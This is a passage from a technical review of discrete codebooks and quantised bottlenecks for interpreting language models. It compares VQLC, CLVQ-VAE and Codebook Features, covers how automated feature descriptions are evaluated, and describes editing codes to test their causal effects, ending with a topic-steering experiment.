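Suppose λ is 0.99, as in VQLC, and the code (1.5, 1.5) starts with a count of 1. If the vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) in a batch map to this code, its count becomes 1.01, its sum becomes (1.545, 1.515), and the code moves to about (1.53, 1.50). If every batch contained the same two vectors, the code would drift toward their average, (3, 1.5). Shortly before it got there, (2, 1) would become closer to the code (2, 0), and from then on the two vectors would have different codes. A codebook can therefore represent different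 strengths, but it needs a separate code for each level.

Without the encoder and decoder, this procedure is close to K-means, a clustering algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its vectors. A trained encoder can change which activations are near each other before the quantiser compares them.

### Dead codes and uneven use

If no vectors are assigned to a code, nothing pulls it toward the data, so it can stay dead for the rest of training. When a code has gone unused for 100 steps in a row, VQLC moves it onto one of the encoder outputs farthest from their assigned codes, reviving at most two codes per step. Bricken and colleagues similarly resampled dead latents by pointing them at badly reconstructed inputs.

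Choosing good starting codes also helps to prevent dead codes. VQLC starts with the encoder output farthest from the average, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes CLVQ-VAE, which instead starts its codebook from K-means centres. During training, CLVQ-VAE also chooses at random among the five nearest codes, favouring the closer ones, so that more codes get used.

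They use perplexity to measure how evenly the autoencoder uses its codes. Perplexity is the number of equally common codes that would give the same entropy. Their results suggest that sampling from the nearest few codes, rather than always taking the nearest, makes little difference. With 400 codes and a film review dataset, always taking the nearest code gave a perplexity of 207, and sampling from the nearest five gave 211. The commitment weight β had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 cut the perplexity from 210 to 24. In a separate comparison, perplexity grew more slowly than the number of codes, rising from 30 with 50 codes to 185 with 1,200.

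### How much a code can carry

A choice among K codes carries at most log₂K bits, so one code out of 32 carries at most 5 bits. A choice of k units out of K carries at most log₂C(K, k) bits, where C(K, k) is the number of possible sets. For a sparse autoencoder with 100 active latents out of 16,384, this limit is about 875 bits, not counting the latents' strengths. Recording each strength with only 4 bits would add 400.

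These are upper limits, and uneven use of the codes lowers the actual amount. If one of the 32 codes appears on half of all tokens and the other 31 share the rest equally, the average is about 3.5 bits per token.

Low capacity makes a codebook easy to read, because one person can look through examples for all 32 codes and every token has a single label. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has too many for one person to review, and explaining one token may require descriptions of 100 of them.

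Quantising the bottleneck makes reconstruction worse, particularly when features combine freely. Suppose an activation is the sum of 20 independent features, each present half the time, with perpendicular directions of equal length. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct it exactly with 20 latents. A codebook would need one entry for each combination, or 1,048,576 entries. A codebook with 32 entries could represent every combination of five features, which would explain a quarter of the variance, but it would leave out the other 15 features.

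### Codebooks inside a fine-tuned model

One way to relax this limit is to use several codes at once. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) does this with codebooks inside the language model itself, either one on each attention head, just before the head's output enters the residual stream, or one on each MLP block. Each codebook compares the activation with all its codes by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, and outputs the sum of the k most similar codes.

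The chosen codes are added without weights, so their lengths must be right for the sum to approximate the activation. For x = (2, 1) and the three codes above, the two most similar are (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 0). Their sum is (3.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 2.5, compared with 0.5 for (1.5, 1.5) alone. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it also doesn't stop the codes from growing during training. Tamkin and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction loss that pulls the chosen codes toward the activation. They stop the gradient at the activation so this loss moves only the codes, the reverse of the commitment loss.

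The language model and its codebooks train together, mainly on the usual next-token loss. This assumes that the model can learn to predict text using a small number of fixed vectors. Each codebook has 10,000 codes by default. Choosing 8 of them carries at most 91 bits, whereas a head's output in the larger model tested is 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits at 16 bits each.

They fine-tuned a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. They also fine-tuned the 24-layer Pythia-410M on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

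| Data | Codebooks | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | none | 1.57 | 59.3% |
| TinyStories | attention heads, k = 8 | 1.66 | 57.9% |
| TinyStories | MLP block, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.5% |
| WikiText-103 | none | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| WikiText-103 | attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| WikiText-103 | attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| WikiText-103 | MLP blocks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
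| WikiText-103 | MLP blocks in 16 groups, k = 64 in each | 2.57 | 48.5% |

The models in the rows without codebooks are also fine-tuned, which makes the comparison fair. The TinyStories model had a loss of 1.82 before fine-tuning, so even the attention version with k = 8 would look like an improvement over the original model.

On TinyStories, the codebooks reduced performance little or not at all. On WikiText-103, the attention version with k = 8 gave the correct next token about 28% less probability (geometric mean). Its accuracy nearly matched that of a fine-tuned model with 160 million parameters, so adding the codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by 60%. The MLP blocks were harder to quantise. Splitting each block's output into 16 parts, each with its own codebook, improved the result, but every token then has 1,024 active codes per layer, which makes the codes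 much harder to read.

The codebooks also slow the model down. Pythia-410M generated 14.8 tokens per second without them and 4.6 with them, which rose to 7.2 with a faster method for finding similar codes.

Many codes went unused. In a small model trained on sequences of digits, between 11 and 3,071 of the 10,000 codes in each codebook were active after training. Models that started with fewer codes were less accurate, so the extra codes seem to help during training even if they end up unused. Most active codes in the single-layer models had a comprehensible meaning, but Stanford AI Lab acknowledges in its summary of the work that many codes in the 24-layer model look uninterpretable at a glance.

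### Codes from stored activations

VQLC leaves the language model unchanged and learns 400 codes from its stored activations. Each token gets one code, which carries at most 8.6 bits. Yu and colleagues apply it to the last layer of models that classify film reviews, online comments and news articles. They assume that tokens with the same code share a meaning that matters for the task, which is more plausible for a narrow task than for general text. They also drop words that occur fewer than five times and sample 20 occurrences of each remaining word, so common words influence the codes much less than they would in running text.

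VQLC's main advantage over older clustering methods is that it uses less memory. With 500,000 activations of 2,048 numbers each, VQLC took about 9 minutes and used 2.5 GB, while K-means took about 7 minutes and used 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 activations. It used 229 GB for 200,000, which form about 20 billion pairs, and failed on larger sets. The hierarchical clustering figures are for ordinary memory and the others are for graphics card memory, but the gap is too large for that to matter. VQLC uses less memory than K-means because it processes the data in small batches. Some versions of K-means do this too, so the memory saving alone is not a strong reason to prefer a trained codebook.

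CLVQ-VAE also has 400 codes and uses one per token, but it predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, such as layer 32 from layer 28 in LLaMA-2-7B. Transcoders make a similar prediction across a single block. The residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, and Garg and colleagues want one code to represent what would otherwise look like a separate feature in each layer. The method assumes that the step of interest happens between the two chosen layers, and each pair of layers needs its own autoencoder.

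The encoder keeps its output close to the original activation by mixing the activation with a learned transformation of it and limiting the transformation's share to a half. With this limit raised to 1, the perplexity of code use fell from 211 to 63.

The decoder makes the codes harder to interpret. It is a six-layer transformer that receives the encoder's unquantised output as well as the codes, so a good reconstruction does not show that the codes contain the necessary information. The researchers argue that the unquantised output carries low-level details, leaving the codes free to represent broader concepts. When they removed it, the codes became more similar to one another in eight of nine comparisons. The decoder can also use the whole text at every position, while LLaMA's own layers can use only the current and earlier tokens, so the decoder may predict the later layer in a way that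 LLaMA cannot. Its attention computation grows with the square of the text's length, whereas a sparse autoencoder's computation grows in proportion to the length.

Codes can also come from an existing sparse autoencoder, by keeping only the index of the strongest latent (the argmax). This needs no new training, and researchers have used such codes to search for circuit heads. The method assumes that the strongest latent is the most informative, which may be wrong because latents can have very different typical strengths, and one that is strong on almost every input may hide a more specific one. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 also uses a single latent, but it keeps the latent's strength and learns its directions under that restriction, whereas taking the argmax after training discards latents that the original autoencoder relied on.

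Yu and colleagues tried this with a released Qwen-Scope dictionary. When they labelled each token in the news articles with its single strongest latent, they got 1,834 different codes. Using the set of its five strongest latents raised the number to 176,251, which removed most of the advantage of having a short list of codes.

### Bits and grids

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder with many units, each of which is either on or off, with no varying strength. The encoder computes a weighted sum for each unit and outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The decoder adds up the directions of the units that are on, plus a fixed offset. The step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. This slope is 0.25 when the sum is zero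 but less than 0.01 when the sum is 5, so a unit learns mostly from inputs that put its sum near zero.

Two penalties encourage the units to switch on rarely and independently. The first is on the entropy of each unit across a batch, which is low if the unit hardly ever switches on. The second is on the covariance between units, which is large if they switch on and off together. A sparse autoencoder's usual penalty is computed on each input separately, so it can leave some latents active on nearly every input, which the batch penalties are meant to prevent. Using them assumes that the underlying features are mostly absent and roughly independent.

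Cho and colleagues trained their autoencoder on about 6.6 million activations from a layer of Llama 3.2-1B. The autoencoder's 8,192 units can carry at most 8,192 bits per activation. In a separate analysis of the same model, they estimated the actual entropy at less than 700 bits. That is still far more than a single code carries, and people would have to interpret the units much as they interpret sparse latents.

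In layer 11, Cho and colleagues counted 5,464 active units in the binary autoencoder, compared with 3,417 in a TopK autoencoder of the same width. However, some of the difference may come from continuous features spread over several binary units. When they combined groups of four bits into one number with 16 possible values, the number of active units fell to 2,841 and the reconstruction error fell by 40%. The binary version's error was higher than the TopK autoencoder's in all five layers they tested, by about 25% to 100%, even though the TopK autoencoder used only 15 latents per input. They do not consider this gap significant.

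Finite scalar quantisation has no learned codebook. The encoder produces a few numbers, and the quantiser rounds each one to the nearest of a few fixed levels. Five numbers with two levels each give 32 possible codes, and two numbers with five levels each give 25. Training still needs a straight-through gradient, but it has no commitment loss and no code vectors to update or revive. If the levels are the whole numbers from 0 to 4, then (2, 1) and (4, 2) get different codes even though they point in the same direction, so the codes keep some information about strength. The method depends on a few rounded numbers being enough to summarise the activation, and each number may have no meaning of its own. It was developed for image models, and how well its codes match a language model's features is an open question.

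### The original model or a changed one

The most important choice is whether to put the codebook inside the model and fine-tune it, or to train the codebook on stored activations.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning means "interpreting a new network rather than the original one", which makes it harder to compare codes with a published circuit. If we fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with codebooks, its heads might have different roles in the indirect object task. A mismatch with the published 26-head circuit could mean that the codes were poor or that the circuit had changed. Before comparing them, we would have to repeat the ablation and patching experiments on the fine-tuned model.

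Training on stored activations does not change the circuit, but the codes may lose information that the model uses. Tamkin and colleagues tested this by freezing the language model, training their attention codebooks on reconstruction alone, and running the model with the codes in place of the original activations. Next-token accuracy was 51.7% on TinyStories, compared with 57.9% for the full method, and 28.4% on WikiText-103, compared with about 46%.

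The choice of loss does not explain the gap. Training the codebooks on next-token prediction, with the model still frozen, gave 47.1% on TinyStories and 31.2% on WikiText-103. The rest of the model seems to need to adapt to the codes. But this was a severe test, because every attention head passed through a codebook at once and errors could build up over 24 layers. The researchers also did not tune the frozen versions thoroughly. A codebook on a single head would probably disrupt the model less, which we could check with the logit difference.

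Training on stored activations is therefore safer for work on the IOI circuit, because any loss of information can be measured and the known circuit can still be used to check the results. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the aim is a model that is easier to inspect and edit, and some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### Arguments for and against discrete codes

A latent's strength can be hard to interpret. If a latent for months has a strength of 0.52, this might reflect uncertainty about whether the word is a month, or the word might be only loosely related to months. A single direction can also stand for different things at different strengths. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, a later layer computes x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7, where x is the strength of one direction. The first result is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above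 2, so the layer can treat low, medium and high strengths as three separate features. A code avoids this ambiguity because it is either present or absent.

Weak activations in a sparse autoencoder can also hide information. A latent may respond to months when it is strongly active but carry something else when it is weakly active, and researchers who look only at the strongest examples will miss this. A quantised bottleneck avoids the problem because a code is either used or contributes nothing. This advantage is smaller over TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders than over the L1 autoencoders of 2023, because TopK and JumpReLU also remove most weak activations.

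The argument also depends on whether the model runs on the codes. If it does, later layers receive information from that head only through them. When the codebook is instead trained on stored activations, the model still uses the original vectors, including everything the codes leave out, so the absence of weak activations in the autoencoder is not evidence of what the model passes on.

The clearest practical benefit of quantised codes is that they are easy to count. We can test whether any of 32 codes tracks repeated names with a table of 64 numbers, two counts for each code. With continuous latents, we would first have to choose a threshold for calling each one active, and the result could depend on that choice. Editing is also simpler, because we can replace one code with another without choosing a strength.

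The main argument against discrete codes is that one code must stand for a whole combination of features. For example, the output of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit contains both a name and a position. With 100 possible names and two positions, a sparse autoencoder could represent this with 102 latents, one for each name and each position. A codebook that uses one code at a time would need 200 codes, one for each combination. No code would stand for a position alone, so to identify a position we would have to notice that 100 codes share it.

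A smaller codebook has to merge some of these combinations, and squared error determines which ones. If the names account for more of the variance than the positions, training may group the activations by name and average over the positions. A search for a position code would then find nothing, even though the name mover heads rely on the position signal.

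## Describing what a code responds to

Training gives each latent or code an index and a direction, but not a description of what it responds to. To produce one, researchers collect inputs that activate the latent or code, describe what those inputs share, and check whether the description predicts its activity on new text.

### Choosing the examples

The quickest way to label a latent is to read the inputs that activate it most strongly, but a label based only on these can miss the inputs that activate it more weakly. Delisle and Tan therefore give a language model up to ten of a latent's strongest examples plus five from each quarter of its non-zero activations. Each example contains the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. The test examples come from separate articles, because a description will fit the examples it was based on.

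A code has no activation strength by which to rank its tokens. A random sample of its tokens shows its typical use, and the tokens whose encoder outputs lie farthest from the code show its borderline uses. Studies of quantised codes often list a code's most frequent words instead. This works poorly for the indirect object task, because a code for repeated names and a code for any name would both produce a list of names, and only the surrounding sentences would show the difference.

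### Precision and recall

Suppose that a code is active on 40 of 200 test tokens, and we describe it as "a repeated first name". The counts might look like this:

| | Code active | Code inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 10 | 2 |
| Description does not fit | 30 | 158 |

Precision is the share of tokens fitting the description on which the code is active, here 10 out of 12, or 83%. Recall is the share of the code's active tokens that the description fits, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. The description is usually right where it applies, but it misses three quarters of what the code does. Perhaps the code responds to any repeated noun. The F1 score combines the two measures:

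F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example it is 0.38, much closer to the recall than to the precision. Plain accuracy would be 84%, but always answering "inactive" would already give 80%.

Precision also depends on the proportion of test tokens on which the unit is active. Suppose a description fits 80% of the tokens on which a unit is active and 5% of the others. The description's precision is 94% if the test set has equal numbers of both, but 1.6% in running text where the unit is active on one token in a thousand.

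### Automated descriptions

For large dictionaries, language models do most of the labelling. One model, the explainer, writes a description of a unit from examples that activate it. Another model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the unit is active in new text. In the first version, which Bills and colleagues developed for single neurons in 2023, the scorer estimated how strongly the neuron activated on every token, a method called simulation.

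Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe tests that take less compute in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and predicts whether the unit is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the scorer predicts whether those are the active ones. *Group-SAE* (2024) used both tests on 64 random latents from each autoencoder. Its explainer was given ten passages that activated the latent and ten random ones, so it had some evidence of what doesn't activate the latent.

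The detection score is usually the share of passages that the scorer classifies correctly. If half of the passages activate the unit, guessing gives 0.5. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reported a median of 0.75, which would be halfway between guessing and a perfect score if the test was balanced in this way. Precision tended to be higher than recall, because the descriptions reflected the strongest examples while the test also included weaker ones.

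A low score can come from the unit, the explainer or the scorer. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer labelled the highlighted tokens as active, but labelled the passages as inactive without the highlighting. Across latents, detection scores correlated at 0.73 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with simulation scores, so it's worth reporting more than one score. Delisle and Tan have two language models swap roles as explainer and scorer, which shows whether a result depends on the pairing. A high score doesn't show that a unit reflects anything the transformer learned, since random dictionaries can score almost as well.

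### Near misses and shared labels

Random inactive passages are easy to reject. If a latent responds only to baseball and we label it "sport", few random passages will mention sport, so the label will look precise. Passages about football would show that it is too broad. Delisle and Tan look for such near misses automatically by choosing up to 50 passages on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. With a codebook, the natural equivalent is a token that the quantiser assigned to a neighbouring code. For a code that seems to mean "repeated name", we can also write the near misses ourselves. One sentence might have a third name in place of the repeated one, and another might repeat a noun that isn't a name.

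A description that passes this test may still fit other units equally well, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call "descriptive collision". To check for it, we can use one unit's description to predict the activity of the others. With 32 codes, it's practical to score every description against every code, which takes 1,024 comparisons. In a large dictionary, it's best to start with the units whose directions are most similar. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared 95,206 pairs of latents and found that those with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar descriptions, with a correlation of 0.42.

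A vague label can fail to distinguish two latents. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, for example, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in the test text the first was active on 316 tokens, the second on 57, and both on only 7. The label "words that introduce a noun" would fit both latents, so it would not explain why the dictionary has two.

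### Feature sensitivity

A unit can also be inactive on text that fits its description. For example, the "starts with S" latent was inactive on "short". Such text lowers the description's precision, but random negatives rarely include any, so the usual score hardly changes.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 short passages that activated a latent, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and had the model write ten similar passages. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The prompt contained no description of the latent, so a badly worded label could not lower the score. In early trials, adding automated descriptions made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

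They applied the test to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents in their sample with an automated description score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the latents with high description scores failed to activate on at least half of the text that should have activated them.

Generated text may fail to activate a latent because it doesn't match the text that does. To check this, people compared 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages, and rated only one of the 62 unrelated. The failures therefore seem to be due mostly to the latents rather than the generated text.

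Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size increased in all seven autoencoder designs tested, including Matryoshka, while a higher L0 raised it. These averages leave out many latents, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare ones and those that stopped responding when the text was cut to ten tokens on either side. The second rule would exclude a latent for repeated names if the first mention was usually more than ten tokens back, so we would need longer passages for the indirect object task.

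### The atomic interpretable unit framework

The tests so far evaluate one unit at a time. Zhang and Wang argue that a dictionary should work as a set of "atomic interpretable units", and they derive five requirements from this. Each concept should have only one unit, every concept should have a unit, each unit should stand for only one concept, no unit should go unused, and few units should be active at once.

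Their main new test checks whether a unit stands for one concept. They point out that testing on random text can be uninformative. Suppose a latent responds both to Socrates and to Los Angeles, but to only one token in 10,000. 99% of random 100-token samples will contain no token that activates it. A scorer that always answers "inactive" will be perfect on those samples, even if the description mentions only Socrates.

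In their replacement, the scorer sees three passages, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the latent's range, and uses the description to rank them by activation strength. The score is the share of trials ranked exactly right, which would be about 17% by guessing. To validate the test, they built 80 artificial latents and compared each correct description with one that swapped high and middle activation. The correct description scored higher for all 80 latents with the ranking test, for 67 with sorting into fixed bins of strength, and for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring. Codes have no strength to rank, so this advantage doesn't carry over to them, and detection with enough active examples and near misses is the better choice.

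Zhang and Wang then tested more than 600 autoencoders. They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This small gap was not significant for gated or JumpReLU autoencoders, but it persisted when they changed the explainer and scorer or matched latents by frequency. A wrong label on a dominant latent affects the explanation of more inputs, so those labels are worth checking separately.

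A description can score well even when the unit has more than one meaning. As Zhang and Wang acknowledge, a good score shows that the description predicts the unit's behaviour better than chance, and a description that covers only one of two meanings can do that.

### How researchers have judged quantised codes

Evaluations of quantised codes mostly measure how well a code's contents explain the language model's prediction. Garg and colleagues found the most influential word in each text and looked up its code in CLVQ-VAE. They then showed four language-model judges the text, the model's prediction, and either the code's frequent words or some example sentences. The judges rated how well the code's contents supported the prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

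CLVQ-VAE's average rating was 1.89, compared with 1.82 for a version trained on a single layer, 1.80 for a sparse autoencoder and 1.68 for hierarchical clustering. The paper's abstract reports that the judges ranked CLVQ-VAE's concepts first in 66.7% of comparisons. Each comparison was between two methods' average ratings for a given model and dataset, so we would expect a method no better than the others to win about 50%. The other methods each won 44.4%. The judges agreed strongly about toxic comments (a coefficient of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) but weakly about news articles (0.23).

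Garg and colleagues also showed 14 annotators word clouds for 19 film reviews, without the reviews themselves, and asked them to guess whether the model had classified each review as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering. With CLVQ-VAE, they also agreed with one another more and felt more confident. About half of the chosen predictions were wrong, so a display that only revealed the review's true sentiment would not have helped. The sample is small, though. The annotators mostly gave the same answers, so the 266 judgements per method are closer to 19 independent results, and the gap between the methods amounts to four or five reviews.

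VQLC's results were more mixed. Yu and colleagues had three language models rank its concepts against those from K-means and hierarchical clustering, using 50 texts for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The judges saw the concepts in random order, and the researchers dropped texts on which no two judges agreed. VQLC had the best average rank in eight combinations, hierarchical clustering in three and K-means in one. With LLaMA, VQLC did not come first on any of the three datasets. Its average rank on news articles was 2.08, compared with 1.19 for K-means, although the judges agreed least on that combination.

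### Does guessing the prediction show that the concept is right?

Testing whether people can guess the model's prediction from a code's word cloud favours codes that restate the prediction. If a code simply meant "the model classifies this review as negative", its word cloud would let people guess the prediction every time without explaining what in the review led to it. A more informative code, such as one for courtroom scenes, might be described perfectly and still reveal nothing about the prediction.

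CLVQ-VAE's codes contain a good deal of information about the input's class. For RoBERTa on film reviews, an average of 69% of a code's tokens came from reviews of a single class, compared with 50% for random assignment. CLVQ-VAE assigned the word "entertainment" to one code in a negative review and to another in a positive one. In the first code, 91% of tokens came from negative reviews, and in the second, 97% came from positive ones. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that the codes represent concepts rather than surface words. But we would also expect this result if late layers, which had nearly finished classifying the review, added information about the predicted class to every token's activation.

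The human result shows that the displays carry information about the model's predictions, including its mistakes. Testing a particular label would require the annotators to predict which new tokens receive the code, from a set that includes near misses. Only interventions can test whether the model uses the code's information.

### What a unit promotes

A description can also start from the output, by identifying the tokens a unit makes more likely. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read this from the weights without running any text. For a latent with decoder direction d, they calculate a score for every token t in the vocabulary:

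output score(t) = norm(d) · uₜ

Here uₜ is the vector the model uses to compute the token's logit, and "norm" is the rescaling it applies just before that step. The latent promotes the tokens with high scores. For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" score near the top. Multiplying the latent's encoder weights by each token's starting vector gives a matching score for the input side, which shows which tokens tend to activate the latent.

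A latent counts as having a clear token meaning if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of latents passed on the output side, averaged over all layers. The cut-offs come from the middle of the range in one layer, so the exact share matters less than how it changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early latents passed on the output side, but over half did in the final layer. On the input side, the pass rate was high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Early latents in this model seem to recognise tokens, and late ones seem to predict them.

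The lists also match how latents affect the model's output when it runs. Removing a latent that had passed changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, against 0.02 to 0.13 for a comparable latent that had failed.

VQLC's decoder turns each code into one fixed vector, which we can score in the same way after subtracting the average activation. CLVQ-VAE's decoder also uses the rest of the text, so its codes have no fixed output to score.

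### When the two sides disagree

A description of what activates a unit often differs from a description of what the unit promotes, and both can be right. For example, a latent might be active on "Barack" and promote "Obama", in which case the label should give both. We should test the label on new inputs if we want to know when the unit is active, but its effect on the output matters more if we want to know what it does.

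When a unit's activating inputs are clear but its promoted tokens look random, it may affect where later heads attend instead of adding to the logits directly. Liu and Deng looked for such latents by multiplying decoder directions by the query and key weights of the next layer's heads. Removing these latents changed the relevant attention more than removing comparable ones, with median ratios of at least nine. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work this way by changing the name movers' queries. A code trained on their output could therefore be essential to the task without promoting any name. Finding it would require looking beyond the next layer, because head 7.9, for example, is two layers before the name movers in layer 9.

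When the promoted tokens are clear but the activating inputs seem unrelated, it helps to reread the examples with attention to the word that comes next, since very different sentences can lead to the same word. Paulo and colleagues also scored descriptions of what changes when they intervene on a latent, and found that this explained some latents the usual methods had missed. If neither the activating inputs nor the promoted tokens give a description that also fits new text, the unit should stay unlabelled.

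## Editing codes to test what they do

A code with an accurate description may still not affect the model's answer, so researchers also change codes while the model runs and compare the output with and without the change.

### Removing, swapping and adding

The simplest edit is to remove a unit. For a latent, this means setting its strength to zero, or to its average if it is rarely zero in normal text. A code often can't be removed, because a bottleneck with one code per token always has to use some code. The natural edit is therefore to swap the code for one that the model uses elsewhere. Experimenters can also swap a latent's strength for the strength it had on another prompt.

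The third option is to add a unit where it was absent. Adding a latent also requires choosing its strength. When each token has several codes, the new code usually replaces one of them.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

The edited units then have to go back into the model as an activation. Let h be the original activation, z the strengths of the latents, D the matrix of decoder directions and b the decoder's offset. The reconstruction misses the original by an error e:

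h = b + Dz + e

Suppose the edit changes z to z'. One method is to decode z' and put the result into the model in place of h. The total change to the activation is then:

(b + Dz') − h = D(z' − z) − e

The term D(z' − z) is the intended edit. The term −e deletes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and it would be there even if z' were the same as z. If the output changes, the experimenter cannot tell whether the edit or the compression caused it. The remedy, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call an error-preserving edit, is to add the error back:

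h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' − z)

In an earlier example, an L1 autoencoder encoded the activation (2, 1) with strengths of 1.75 and 0.75. Removing the second latent should lower the second number by 0.75 and leave the first alone. The error-preserving edit does this, giving (2, 0.25). Using the decoder's output instead gives (1.75, 0), which changes both numbers.

For a codebook trained on stored activations, the same reasoning gives h' = h + q' − q, where q and q' are the decoded vectors of the old and new codes. The error is usually larger here because a single code leaves out so much, and the error may contain the information we are trying to change. If a codebook groups activations by name and averages over position, the position stays in the error, and later heads can still use it after the swap. Keeping the error also doesn't guarantee a realistic activation. If h = (2, 1), q = (1.5,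 1.5) and q' = (2, 0), then h' = (2.5, −0.5), which the model might never produce on real text.

Codebooks inside a fine-tuned model avoid the problem. Later layers receive only the codes, so there is no error to keep.

### Swapping states in a finite state machine

Tamkin and colleagues used such a model to test codes on a task where they knew in advance what each edit should do. They built a finite state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. It had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each could lead to 10 randomly chosen states with equal probability. They generated sequences of states and split them into digits, so the path 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. A transformer with 4 layers and 128-dimensional activations learned to predict the next digit. To do this well, it had to work out the current state from two digits and know which states could follow.

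The table shows how well the model did with and without codebooks, where k is the number of codes each codebook uses per token. A transition is valid if the machine allows it.

| Codebooks | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| attention heads only, k = 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| heads and MLP blocks, k = 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| heads and MLP blocks, k = 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
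| heads and MLP blocks, k = 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| heads and MLP blocks, k = 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Next-digit accuracy is low in every row because the next state is random. The ten exits from a state begin with 6.86 different digits on average, so a perfect model would guess the second digit correctly only about 69% of the time, even after seeing the first, and would do much worse on the first digit. The share of valid transitions is more informative, since random digits would produce a valid transition only 10% of the time.

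The researchers analysed the model with k = 1 on both heads and MLP blocks. In the last three MLP blocks, they found "state codes" that appeared on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 in state 40. Other codes responded to a state together with the first digit of the next one. There are 686 such combinations, far more than the 128 dimensions of the activations, so they could not each have had their own neuron.

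The state codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1%. For each code, the researchers found the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall, and these neurons averaged 70.5%. Single neurons are a fairly weak comparison, though. A linear classifier trained on the whole activation would have been harder to beat.

Some codes had a clear meaning but no obvious use. Codes in several attention heads responded to all states with the same first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have nothing in common in the machine. These codes may help a later layer identify the full state, or they may do nothing.

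To test the state codes, the researchers replaced them with the codes for a different state and ran the rest of the model. They then compared the model's prediction with the one for the new state, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. They scaled the divergence so that its value without an edit was 1, and averaged it over 500 random state transitions. Swapping the codes in the MLP blocks moved the prediction almost entirely to the new state. Using the codes for a state plus a digit gave an even closer match. Swapping the codes in a single MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect, so information about the state seems to be spread over several MLP blocks.

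This is strong evidence because each swap had to produce a particular result. An edit that merely damaged the model would be very unlikely to produce the ten exits of the state the experimenter picked. The replacement codes were also ones that the model uses on other sequences, and the codes are all that later layers receive from the MLP blocks. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this model computes with the state codes, as well as the weaker claim that editing them changes the output.

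The model with these codes made valid transitions only 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% without codebooks. It had lost much of the ability that the codes are meant to explain, and the original model may keep track of states differently. With k = 128, the model recovered nearly all of its performance, but a swap would involve up to 128 codes in each block. In later layers, states with similar exits also tended to share a code, which might explain some of the invalid transitions.

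### Steering the topic of a text

Ordinary language has no list of states to check against, so Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes could change what a model writes about. They used the versions of their Wikipedia and children's story models with eight active codes per attention head. To find topic codes, they looked for codes active on more than half of the tokens in a text, then kept those that also appeared in other texts on the same topic.

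They switched these codes on at every token of the prompt and the generated text. The milder edit replaced only the active codes least similar to the head's original output, usually one per topic code. The stronger edit replaced all eight codes in a head with copies of one topic code. A simple classifier then checked whether the text contained words related to the topic. The table gives the share of the Wikipedia model's texts that contained such words.

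| Topic | No edit | Milder edit | Stronger edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
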